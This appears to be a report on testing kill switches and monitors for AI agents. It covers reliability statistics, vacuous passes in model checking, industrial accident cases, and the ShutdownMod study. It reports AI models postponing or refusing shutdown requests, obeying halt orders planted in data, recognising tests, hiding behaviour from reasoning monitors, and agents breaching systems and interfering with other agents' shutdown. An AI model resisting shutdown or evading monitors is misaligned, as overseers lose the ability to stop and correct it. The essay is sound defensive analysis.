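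When the test began, the reactor was running at very low power with most of its control rods withdrawn. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* puts the remaining margin at the equivalent of eight rods, although the rules required at least 15. Thirty-six seconds into the test, someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. As fully withdrawn rods began to move down, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. A sharp rise in power then destroyed the reactor. The IAEA writes that the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor".

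Accounts differ on whether the test itself helped start the surge. The IAEA considers the slowing pumps at least part of the cause. Anatoly Dyatlov, then the plant's deputy chief engineer, disagreed in Nuclear Engineering International, writing that water flow fell by only 10% during the test and that the automatic regulator could handle the effect. Even if Dyatlov was right about the pumps, the staff were keeping the reactor at such low power in order to run the test, and the shutdown mechanism was dangerous in that state.

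The flaw was in the design of the rods, so this was not a random failure of the kind that λ describes. Engineers had discovered it in 1983 at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, but a test improves readiness only if someone repairs what it finds. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and promised changes but made none. The IAEA reports a widespread view that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur.

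The company's tests are far less dangerous, but the same precautions apply. Before each test, someone should write down which protections will be off, for how long, and what would make the team abort. The company should not test the stop command while the monitor is down for maintenance. If a test is delayed by half a day, staff should switch the protections back on while they wait.

### What a run of clean tests shows

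If the stop command works in every one of n tests, how likely is it to fail in an emergency? Suppose that it fails each time with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small p this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, after 30 tests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the command fails at most 10% of the time. To lower that limit to 1%, it needs about 300 tests without a failure, and for 0.1%, the upper edge of SIL 3, about 3,000. If one of the 300 tests fails, the limit is about 1.6% instead of 1%.

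These limits hold only if the tests resemble real emergencies. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* warns that statements such as "we did not observe failures in this sample" can mislead, because ordinary tests may miss the unusual conditions where failures concentrate. Suppose that in 5% of real emergencies an agent has obtained administrator rights and blocks the stop command. If all 300 tests use obedient agents, they can all succeed even though the command fails in at least 5% of real emergencies. DNV's approach is to search for conditions where failure is likely, test those more often than they occur in practice, and then weight the results by how common each condition is. The resulting limit still depends on accurate weights and a realistic test environment.

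The timing of the tests also matters. The definition that RVS reprints includes two kinds of failure in the probability of failure on demand: hidden faults that have appeared since the last proof test, and failures that the demand itself causes. If the company runs 300 tests on one Sunday, it learns a lot about the second kind, such as whether the command sometimes misses an agent that is in the middle of a payment. It learns almost nothing about the first kind, because all 300 tests use the same credential on the same day. If the credential expires in March, the command won't work in April, even though all 300 tests succeeded.

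### Software breaks when something changes

The formula λT/2 was developed for equipment that corrodes, sticks and burns out, but software does not wear out. A stop command that works today will still work next year if nothing around it changes. It breaks when someone moves agents to new servers, replaces the scheduler, changes the agents' permissions or installs a new model. Knight Capital's old trading function lost its ability to stop in 2005, when engineers moved a counter and did not retest the function.

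It is therefore better to count failures per change than per year. If the company makes 200 relevant changes a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the stop command, hidden failures again arise at a rate of 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02 a year. But the risk also depends on when the changes happen. If they are spread evenly over the year, a yearly test gives an average probability of failure of 0.01. If all 200 come in the week after the test, the chance that the command is broken is 2% for almost the whole year, and the average nearly doubles. If they all come in the week before the test, the average is close to zero. Testing after each change removes this dependence on timing, because a fault that the test can find lasts only until the test is over.

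The company cannot run its full test after every change, though. Two hundred tests of nine hours each would put the stop command out of service for a fifth of the year. A five-minute check after each change would take about 17 hours a year and add only 0.002 to the probability of failure, and the company could still run the full test every four months. If the quick check misses the same faults as the full test, those faults still build up. With 60% coverage and a ten-year life, they contribute 0.04 however often the company tests, so widening the test would help more than repeating it more often.

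Even if nobody at the company changes anything, credentials expire, suppliers update their services and attackers find new methods. The monitor is especially vulnerable if it relies on machine learning. The National Academies describe how a trained model's error rate can rise when situations that were rare in its training data become common. If the agents start handling a new type of refund, the monitor may miss dangerous ones even though its code is the same. These changes are a good reason to run some tests on a fixed schedule, even if the company also tests after every change it makes.

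Engineers disagree about whether to assign software a failure probability at all. The software company itemis holds that the numbers for safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to random hardware failures, and that nobody can meaningfully assign probabilities to faults in software or specifications. A bug is either there or not, and the same input produces the same failure every time. For this reason, IEC 61508 also sets development process requirements for each SIL, so a company could not claim SIL 2 for its stop command from a calculation alone.

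However, a bug may stay the same while the situations that trigger it vary. RVS describes a model in which a product is equally likely to fail at every demand throughout its service life, and contrasts it with the average used in IEC 61508, which is mainly designed for hardware. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, argues that purely deterministic rules are no longer enough for systems that contain AI. He proposes collecting a neural network's failure probabilities separately for each range of inputs. For models that keep learning while in use, he considers it important to track their changes at each step.

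The objection is convincing against a failure rate per year, since time alone does not break software. It is weaker against a probability per demand or per change, because chance partly determines which emergency comes and which change someone makes next. The more serious difficulty is measuring that probability. If none of 200 changes in a year breaks the stop command, the company can conclude only, by the rule of three, that each change has less than a 1.5% chance of breaking it, which would still allow three failures a year. To confirm a figure of 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 changes without a failure, or 150 years at its present pace, but it can test after each change without knowing the figure.

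## Checking a shutdown mechanism before an emergency

If the company is going to test its stop command after every change, it needs a precise claim to test. "The command has never failed" won't do, because it is true of any command that nobody has used. A claim that staff can check in advance takes the form of a conditional:

*From every state the system can reach, if someone orders a stop, the system reaches the safe state within a set time and stays there until an authorised person restarts it.*

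The company's specification already allows one minute for the agents to stop and five minutes for the older model to start answering urgent requests. Both periods begin when the engineer issues the command, so they include any delay in delivering it. The words "stays there" matter because a scheduler or another agent may restart a stopped agent.

The conditional presupposes an order that in practice may never come. *The Law of Stop*, a September 2026 paper by Oren Perez, found no usable stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 AI incidents, according to Financial Express. Perez argues that in four out of five of those cases the missing element was legal rather than technical. One way to make an order more likely is to issue it by default. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert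 is false.

### What "stopped" has to cover

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, ahead of formal guidance. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes its main recommendation on shutdown, that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on its agents immediately. The NCSC adds that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that operators may also need to restrict network access quickly and cut the link between the agents and the servers that run the underlying model.

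Running processes are the easiest part to check. Each agent's program repeatedly sends text to the language model and carries out the reply, so ending the program ends the loop. Cutting the link to the model has a similar effect, because the agent no longer receives instructions. Neither measure necessarily stops a script that the agent launched earlier. For example, a script that the agent wrote to process 500 refunds can finish them without the model.

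The company's stop command may work from the scheduler's list, which will not include a child agent that another agent started without going through the scheduler. A test that counts halted agents from the same list would pass anyway, so the company needs a count from a different source, such as the log of the server that runs the model. If any request reaches that server a minute after the stop, some agent is still running. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, which would also let staff see which agent sent the request.

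Credentials can keep working after the agent that used them has been shut down. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC counts keys that give programs access to a service, permissions to act on someone's account, and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's potential "blast radius". Suppose the payment provider issues access tokens that last an hour and does not check whether the company has since withdrawn them. A script with a copy of a token could send 20 refunds a minute, of up to $200 each, for the rest of that hour, up to $240,000 in total. The NCSC advises short credential lifetimes where possible. It also suggests a proxy, an intermediate server that adds the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. The company could then cut off every agent and script that depends on the proxy by closing it, as long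 as there is no other route to the payment provider.

None of these measures affects actions already sent. If the payment provider collects refunds and pays them out every ten minutes, each hijacked agent may have up to 200 refunds waiting there when it stops, worth up to $40,000. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest that a problem is over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions. Staff therefore have to check the provider's records for pending refunds and cancel those they still can. A test should include this step, using refunds to accounts the company controls.

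### Passing because nothing happened

For a small, critical piece of software such as the stop command, engineers can sometimes go beyond testing. In model checking, a form of formal verification, they write a simplified mathematical description of the system, and a program explores every state that the description allows. Leaving out the requirement to stay stopped, they could ask the program to check

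always (stop → safe within one minute),

where the arrow means "if … then". If the checker finds a run that breaks the rule, it prints that run as a counterexample. If it finds none, it reports a pass.

In logic, however, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. "Every stop order is obeyed" is therefore true of a description in which nobody orders a stop. Logicians call this vacuous truth. It can arise from a small slip, such as an engineer setting the stop signal to "off" while working on another part of the description and forgetting to release it. The checker then reports a pass that looks the same as one for a working stop command.

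Vacuous passes are common. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, who verified hardware designs at IBM, reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001) that typically 20% of the formulas they checked passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about its surroundings. The figure comes from one group's practice, not a survey, and applies to first runs, before engineers have cleaned up their descriptions. A company formally checking its stop command for the first time is also at that early stage.

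The remedy is to ask for a witness, a run in which someone does order a stop and the system does reach the safe state. Beer and colleagues obtain one by changing the formula. To apply their method here, replace the "then" part with something that is always false:

always (stop → false).

This formula is true of a run if nobody orders a stop during it. If the checker reports that it holds on every run, the original pass was vacuous. Otherwise, the checker prints a counterexample, which is a run that contains a stop order. The original formula holds on every run, so the system must also have reached the safe state in time in the counterexample. An engineer can then read that run step by step and see whether it looks like a real shutdown.

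A pass can also be empty because the "then" part would have been true anyway. Suppose the company tests its command at four on a Sunday morning and no agent sends a payment afterwards. If no customer had asked for a refund since midnight, the agents would have sent no payments without the command either. The check for this replaces "stop" in the formula with something that is always true. If the system still passes, the stop order had no influence on the result.

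Ordinary tests need both safeguards. Before giving the stop order, staff should confirm that the test agents are sending refunds to dummy accounts. They should also do a control run without the stop order to check that the refunds continue. Any report to management that says "100% of stop orders obeyed" should also give the number of orders, which was zero in this company's first year.

### Choosing the moment of the stop

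One successful test shows that a stop command can work from one state, but the claim that an agent will stop whenever it is told to covers every state. An agent may be idle, reading a message, changing a customer's record, waiting for a payment provider to confirm a refund, retrying a refund that timed out, or starting another agent. A stop command can work in most of these states and fail in one. For example, if the agent's program reads new commands only between actions and the payment provider never replies, the agent keeps waiting and never reads the stop command.

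Suppose that agents spend 2% of their running time in the faulty state. If staff stop an agent at random moments, each test has a 98% chance of missing that state, and 100 tests all miss it with probability

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

So there is a 13% chance that 100 tests will all miss the fault. For a state that takes up only 0.1% of running time, the chance is 90%. If the company instead lists the states and issues the stop once in each, it will find the fault with one test per state, or 12 tests for 12 states.

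Engineers have to hold an agent in a chosen state to stop it there. They can connect a test agent to a fake payment provider that accepts a refund but delays its confirmation, and issue the stop during the delay. They can do the same with a database that locks a record halfway through a change.

One test per state is enough only if the fault shows every time. If the command fails half the time in the faulty state, one test in that state has a 50% chance of finding the fault, and five tests have a 97% chance. 300 agents with 12 states each have more than 10³²³ joint states, so the company can test only a few that look risky, such as all 300 agents waiting for the payment provider at once.

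The method also relies on a complete list of states. Some randomly timed tests are worth keeping because they can hit a state missing from the list. But they will rarely hit a state that the agent is seldom in, even if that state is important. For example, a monitor for dangerous refunds will tend to trigger while an agent is sending refunds, so most emergency stops may arrive in a state that takes up only 2% of an ordinary day.

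### ShutdownMod: inserting a stop request into recorded work

An agent built on a language model may also respond differently to the same order at different points in its work. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues measured this in *ShutdownMod* (October 2026). They take the record of an agent's work on a task, cut it off at some point and insert a request to stop. They then give the shortened record to the model under test, as if the work were its own and still in progress, and note how it responds. They block any task commands it issues.

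The records came from three sources, with 50 tasks or sessions from each. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 of tasks on a computer's command line, and SWE-chat of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers tested seven models at ten sampled positions per record with six different requests, for a planned total of 63,000 tests. The requests were:

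- a direct instruction to stop;
- an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer;
- a production incident that needs the agent's computing resources;
- a shutdown signal from a scheduler;
- a notice that the requesting team has cancelled the task;
- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

Such a message could come from an attacker, since attackers also plant instructions in the data that agents read. Biyani and colleagues therefore signed each request cryptographically and put the trusted operator's key fingerprint, a short code that identifies the key, in the model's initial instructions. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask the test software to check the signature. If it asked for a check, it then still had to respond to the shutdown request.

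The researchers counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or went on issuing task commands. Some responses, such as empty or wrongly formatted ones, neither registered a stop nor counted as non-compliant. The table gives the percentage of responses that registered a stop, followed by the percentage that were non-compliant.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
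|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4 / 0.9 | 73.9 / 11.7 | 89.9 / 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6 / 3.6 | 71.5 / 8.5 | 97.4 / 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3 / 0.3 | 94.1 / 3.9 | 93.1 / 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2 / 0.6 | 98.8 / 1.1 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.4 / 0.4 | 98.6 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.7 / 0.3 | 98.0 / 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 97.1 / 0.1 | 93.9 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.0 |
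| All models | 96.8 / 0.8 | 90.3 / 3.6 | 96.7 / 1.4 |

The paper's main measure is non-compliance, which suits its question of whether models resist, but an operator should look at how often models fail to register a stop. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 never resisted but failed to register a stop in about 6% of tests. Across all models, nearly 10% of the Terminal-Bench responses registered no stop. A live agent that has not registered a stop may carry on at its next step. The 10% figure leaves out some faulty replies, because the researchers excluded 2.4% of the Terminal-Bench responses for a formatting error.

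Averages also hide large differences between requests. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen was non-compliant in 27% of tests that cited a production incident but in 2% of those that announced a cancelled task. On SWE-chat, its worst result, 18%, came from the plain instruction to stop. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench also fell from 22% when the request came in the first tenth of the record to 3% when it came in the last, while DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from under 2% to 6%. Someone who tested DeepSeek only at the start of its tasks would have underestimated the problem by a factor of almost four. Position in a record is only a rough substitute for the agent's state, but a company could use the same method and choose where to cut each record based on the agent's state, for instance just after each refund.

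### Why models did not stop, and whether the tests looked like tests

A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason they gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (39%). Most of these responses came from Qwen, and few had used the signature check. The share of responses that put the task first ranged from 12% on SWE-bench to 26% on SWE-chat, and others said the work was nearly finished. Kimi read one budget warning as a deadline and wrote that it had to apply its fix before the budget ran out. On SWE-bench, 52% gave no reason. The paper does not treat these stated reasons as evidence of what caused the behaviour.

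Some of the non-compliance looks more like a mistake than resistance. On SWE-chat, 46% of the non-compliant responses to the direct instruction accepted the order, asked for no delay and then chose "postpone" instead of "stop". The agent keeps running either way, but clearer names for the options might fix this kind of mistake, while they probably wouldn't fix a model that ranks its task above the order.

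Models sometimes did not comply even after the test software had confirmed the operator's identity from the signature. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. Because the models chose whether to check the signature, these shares cannot show whether checking makes a model more or less likely to stop.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the six requests on the two benchmarks without signatures or any way to verify them. Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 12% to 47.5% for Qwen, from 4% to 29% for Kimi and from zero to 23% for Fable 5. They then planted the overseer's emergency halt in files and query results that the agent read during its task. The agent should ignore a halt planted this way, but Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok in 15, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Readily obeying unsigned orders therefore exposes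 a model to false shutdowns, but a model that distrusts them may fail to stop when it needs to. With only 32 planted requests per model, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 26 and zero is too large to be chance.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The researchers had two other models estimate from the transcripts how likely each conversation was to be an evaluation, rather than asking the tested models whether they had noticed. Before the stop request appeared, the average was 0.92 for SWE-bench and 0.97 for Terminal-Bench, so the benchmark tasks already looked like tests. SWE-chat started at 0.43 and rose to 0.79 with the request. Genuine transcripts from everyday use, which the researchers used to calibrate the judge models, averaged 0.81. Because the judges gave such high scores even to real use, their scores are more useful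 for comparing the three sources than as probabilities. The comparison favours SWE-chat's recorded developer sessions as test material, and the company could build its own tests from its agents' customer records.

### A request to the model and a stop outside it

ShutdownMod measures whether a model complies with a request. A registered stop in these tests is text, and Biyani and colleagues state that it does not establish a lasting shutdown of the process. Another program has to act on that text, end the agent and keep it from restarting.

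A request alone would not meet the company's specification, which requires every agent to halt. If each of 300 agents complies with a request 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Each agent would have to comply 99.98% of the time to raise that chance to 95%. By the rule of three, the company would need about 17,500 tests without a failure to support that figure, and it would have to repeat them for each new model.

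A stop can instead act outside the model, so that it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The accountants' institute ICAEW describes a kill switch of this kind, an infrastructure control that immediately removes an agent's access to an organisation's systems. Ending processes, withdrawing credentials and closing the proxy are also stops of this kind. They can fail if a credential has expired or the list of agents is incomplete, but not because a model keeps working to complete a nearly finished task.

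The request is still useful, because an agent that cooperates can leave its work in order. An outside stop may interrupt it after it has marked a refund as paid but before it has sent the money. The company could send the request first, allow ten seconds and then apply the outside stop to every agent, including those that said they had stopped.

A test of this arrangement can pass even if the outside stop is broken, because the stop has nothing to halt if every test agent honours the request within ten seconds. The test therefore needs an agent that ignores the request, such as a script that keeps sending refunds to a dummy account whatever it receives. The company should also avoid passing the shutdown order from one agent to another, since researchers reported in September 2026 that AI agents in controlled experiments sometimes interfered with the shutdown of other agents.

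### Deepwater Horizon: an automatic shut-off with two wiring faults

An outside stop can have hidden failures of its own. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing eleven people. The well had a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. An automatic function called the deadman was supposed to close the blades if the rig lost its electrical power, communications and hydraulic connection to the preventer. Two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each do this alone.

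In the second volume of its report on the explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board (2014) found wiring and battery faults in both pods. In the blue pod, a wiring error had drained a battery, and the pod could not operate the blades. In the yellow pod, someone had miswired a valve that two electric coils were meant to open together. The faulty wiring made the coils work against each other, which should have kept the valve shut. But one of the yellow pod's batteries had also run down, leaving only one coil with power. The board concluded that this coil opened the valve on its own and that the blades closed.

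By this account, the shut-off worked because two faults cancelled each other. If a technician had replaced the flat battery without finding the wiring error, the yellow pod would have failed too. A test that powered one coil at a time could easily have missed the error, since each coil could open the valve alone. A useful test has to trigger the whole function with both coils powered, as in an emergency, and check each pod separately, because one working pod can hide a failed one. The board found that the companies regularly tested the parts of the preventer the crew used in everyday drilling, but did not regularly inspect or test the emergency systems for hidden failures.

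Investigators disagree about whether the deadman activated at all. DNV, which examined the recovered preventer for the US government, concluded in 2011 that the blades most likely closed two days after the explosion, when an underwater vehicle triggered them in a different way. It could not rule out that the deadman had closed them. If DNV is right, the automatic shut-off may have failed completely on the night of the explosion.

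The blades did not seal the well, regardless of when they closed. They could seal it only if the drill pipe was near the centre, and the blowout had left the pipe buckled and partly outside their reach. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the blades punctured the pipe instead of cutting it cleanly, and more oil and gas escaped. The release lasted 87 days. The company's stop command could also cause further harm, on a smaller scale, if it interrupts an agent that is waiting for a refund to be confirmed and the agent's recovery routine sends the refund again. A test in that state should therefore check for duplicate refunds as well as whether the agents stopped.

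## Checking a tripwire that has stayed silent

A working stop command doesn't help if no alarm prompts anyone to issue it. At the Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London, staff began filling a tank with petrol on the evening of 10 December 2005. At about three in the morning the tank's level gauge stuck, so the control room display showed a steady level while petrol kept flowing in. The tank's ordinary alarms relied on the same gauge, so they didn't sound. A separate high-level switch should have sounded an alarm and shut off the flow, but it did neither. The tank overflowed for more than 20 minutes before the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

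*Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), a report by Britain's regulators for major hazard sites, traces the switch's failure to a missing padlock. The switch had a test lever that someone had to return to its working position and lock there after each test. The installers did not fit a padlock because they thought it was only meant to prevent tampering. Without it, the lever could drop to a position where the switch no longer responded to a rising level, so a test could succeed and still leave the switch inoperable. The switch had given no warning, unlike the gauge, which had stuck 14 times in little more than three months.

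The company's monitor has also been silent for a year, which proves little about whether it works. Staff can learn more by planting a known example of the danger, running the monitor on records from a past incident, or simulating an incident.

### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, staff check whether the planted example sets off the alarm and how long that takes. The antivirus industry's standard example is the EICAR file, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research. It is a string of 68 characters that also runs as a program on the old operating system DOS, where it only prints a short message. Antivirus makers have agreed that their software will report the file as if it were a virus, so anyone can use it to check that a scanner is on and can raise an alarm, without having to handle a real virus.

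A scanner that recognised only the EICAR file would pass this test, so a failed test is more informative than a successful one. Still, a success shows that the tripwire is working, which waiting cannot do. The company's managers started with a 10% chance that their monitor was dead. If they plant a fake refund and the page arrives, that chance falls to zero for the time being, but they still don't know what share of real dangers the monitor would catch.

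Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a filter that depended too heavily on a planted marker. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's August risk report, describes how the company tried to keep its training data free of certain published conversation logs in which an earlier model had behaved deceptively during an experiment. Anthropic added a "canary string", a unique piece of meaningless text, to the web pages so that its filter could recognise and exclude them. But some people had copied the logs before the string was added, and the filter missed the unmarked copies. Other safeguards also failed, and material from the logs entered the training data of several generations of models. A test page containing the string could have been filtered out correctly while the unmarked copies were getting through.

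Where staff plant the example also matters. If the company writes its fake refund directly into the monitor's input, the page will arrive even if a third of the agents' logs no longer reach the monitor. To test log delivery as well, staff need to have a test agent on each group of servers send the refund.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 about 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic models without working safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. A single planted request could have exposed the fault on the first day, because it would have gone through unblocked and left no entry in the log. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends planting such requests regularly and treating the whole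 defence as compromised if one gets through.

Airports run seeded tests on the people who screen bags. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the picture was a test, whether or not they reported it. Managers can use the results to measure each screener's detection rate, and screeners can practise on objects they would otherwise almost never see.

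That practice matters because people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found the same tendency in newly trained US airport screeners. They also found that giving volunteers short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses in the long stretches between, when targets were rare. Planted threats may therefore improve screeners' performance as well as measure it, provided that screeners cannot tell them from real threats.

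A screener's score on images inserted into X-rays measures only how well the screener reads X-ray images. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches.

### Replay

A replay shows whether and how early the detector would have raised the alarm in a real incident, so nobody has to guess what the danger would look like. It requires records of the incident. Anthropic still had the contractors' conversations, so after finding the fault it ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent. Staff then read 62 flagged conversations that were not part of authorised attack tests and found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help. This is good evidence of what happened during those eleven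 months, but weaker evidence of what the original safeguard would have reported, because Sonnet 5 is a different detector. In another case in *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, staff could not establish why an agent had deleted a large number of tasks, because the logs were missing.

OpenAI makes a much stronger claim, based on its own records. It writes that if its expanded monitoring system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team "more than a day before" the agents breached Hugging Face. After that break-in, OpenAI expanded the AI monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and those responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

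The breach began on July 11, but OpenAI discovered it only after an alert on July 19, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If the claim about the new monitor is correct, the monitor would have raised the alarm more than nine days sooner. The claim is plausible, since the agents had been reaching the public internet since July 8 and were leaving each other messages.

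However, the replay is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in the next incident. OpenAI revised the monitor after it knew what the agents had done, and engineers with that knowledge can easily choose instructions and thresholds that fit the incident, even without meaning to. Adelard notes that developers typically assess a trained model on completely independent test data. The equivalent here would be to freeze the monitor and run it on an incident that its developers had not studied. Anthropic has published the transcript of one such incident, in which one of its own models took offensive actions on the real internet.

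OpenAI's claim also doesn't include a count of false alarms. A monitor that paged someone about every cybersecurity test would have caught this incident too. OpenAI also claims that the safeguards it gives to customers would have flagged the models' output in the test as unsafe. But the test asked models to exploit software vulnerabilities, so those safeguards would probably have flagged authorised work as well, which is why OpenAI had switched them off. To make the replay more convincing, OpenAI could run the new monitor on all the ordinary tests from the same month and publish how often it paged someone.

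An earlier page might not have led to an earlier stop, either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, and that on-call staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert. The new rule might have changed that decision if somebody had classed the alert as severe. Because the alert was genuine, responders could not have shown that it was false and would then have had to pause the test.

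Goryachev (2026) explains in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that the 30 minutes are the time allowed for checking the alert, not for stopping the agent, and that OpenAI has not stated how long the whole process takes. If notification and checking each take the full half hour, an hour passes before anyone orders the pause. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and it told Congress that it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

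Replaying old records also cannot show how an agent would respond to the detector. In a second replay, OpenAI tried its "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks actions that need special permissions. In preliminary experiments, the mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. That is a good result for a tripwire, because one flagged action is enough to raise an alarm. Missed actions matter more if the mode has to block dangerous actions. An agent whose first attempt fails may try something else, which the old records do not contain.

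The next model may also reason differently from the last one. Anthropic found that some of its training accidentally rewarded models for what they wrote in their private reasoning, which can teach a model to write what the grader wants to see. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the model with the highest rate of such errors, Claude Mythos Preview, was also noticeably better at concealing forbidden behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. This does not prove that the errors caused the concealment, but it is a reason to repeat a replay with fresh records when a company changes its model.

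### Simulated scenarios

If a danger has never occurred, there are no records of it to test a tripwire against. Staff can instead simulate the danger and measure how often the tripwire detects it. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), propose doing this continually while an AI system is running. They argue that an emergency button may come too late because someone must first notice that the system has gone wrong.

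The testing program runs beneath the virtual machine that hosts the AI system, where the system cannot see or change it. At random intervals, the program adjusts a simulated environment until it matches the system's real surroundings. It then copies the system and connects the copy to the simulation while the original keeps working. The program generates a situation with a known correct response and presents it to the copy. If the copy responds correctly, the program deletes it and the original continues. If not, the program shuts both down.

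One of their examples is a detector, an AI firewall that screens traffic to a web server and has gradually learned to let some harmful traffic through. Simulating many kinds of attack could reveal this before a real attack did. The company could test its monitor similarly, by running a copy of it on simulated logs and counting the dangerous refunds it fails to report. The live monitor would keep running, and the test wouldn't page any engineers.

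Arnold and Scheutz state that passing the test does not guarantee good behaviour. The test can find only the kinds of failure that its scenario generator can produce. It can also run only when the simulation matches the real surroundings, so the moments that are hardest to simulate go untested.

Another difficulty is that the system may recognise the test. Arnold and Scheutz cite Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An agent that suspects a test may likewise misbehave less, or in a different way, and then the monitor is tested on behaviour unlike what it would face in real use. Arnold and Scheutz reply that generating a scenario together with its answer is easy but working out the answer is computationally hard, so a system is unlikely to fake one. This does not fully solve the problem, because a system only has to recognise a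 test to behave cautiously until it ends. The benchmark tasks in the ShutdownMod study looked like tests from the start.

An agent can also treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes one incident, whose transcript Anthropic published, in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Its actions were consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make this more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions. One transcript is not enough to establish how well simulated tests carry over to real situations, but it shows that a model's statements about whether it is in a test are a poor guide to how it will act.

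### What an average detection rate hides

Anthropic has tested an AI monitor that looks for sabotage by the coding agents its employees use. The tests used transcripts of agents doing something harmful. The first two columns below come from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. The last column shows the lowest true detection rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence, if the transcripts are a fair sample.

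| Test material | Caught | Lowest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 187 artificial transcripts of subtle attacks | 91% | 87% |
| 37 simple transcripts from the UK's AI Security Institute | 100% | 92% |
| 46 transcripts from other outside researchers | 98% | 90% |
| 5 real transcripts that staff edited by hand | 100% | 55% |

So the most realistic material is also the scarcest. Older models wrote some or all of the text in the 187 artificial transcripts and the 37 simple ones, while the monitor ran on a newer and more capable model, so a current agent might be harder to catch.

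Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports much worse results from a tougher test, in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 of the 40 in every run. Axios also reports that it caught 50% of the malicious behaviour overall.

It would be natural to read 50% as a coin toss, so that any attack has an even chance of detection each time. If that were true, and the runs were independent, the chance of missing the same attack ten times in a row would be

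0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or about once in a thousand. Among 40 attacks, one would expect 0.04 that the monitoring never caught, and there were 20. The same calculation gives 0.04 attacks caught every time, and there were 8. So the attacks differed greatly in how visible they were to the monitoring.

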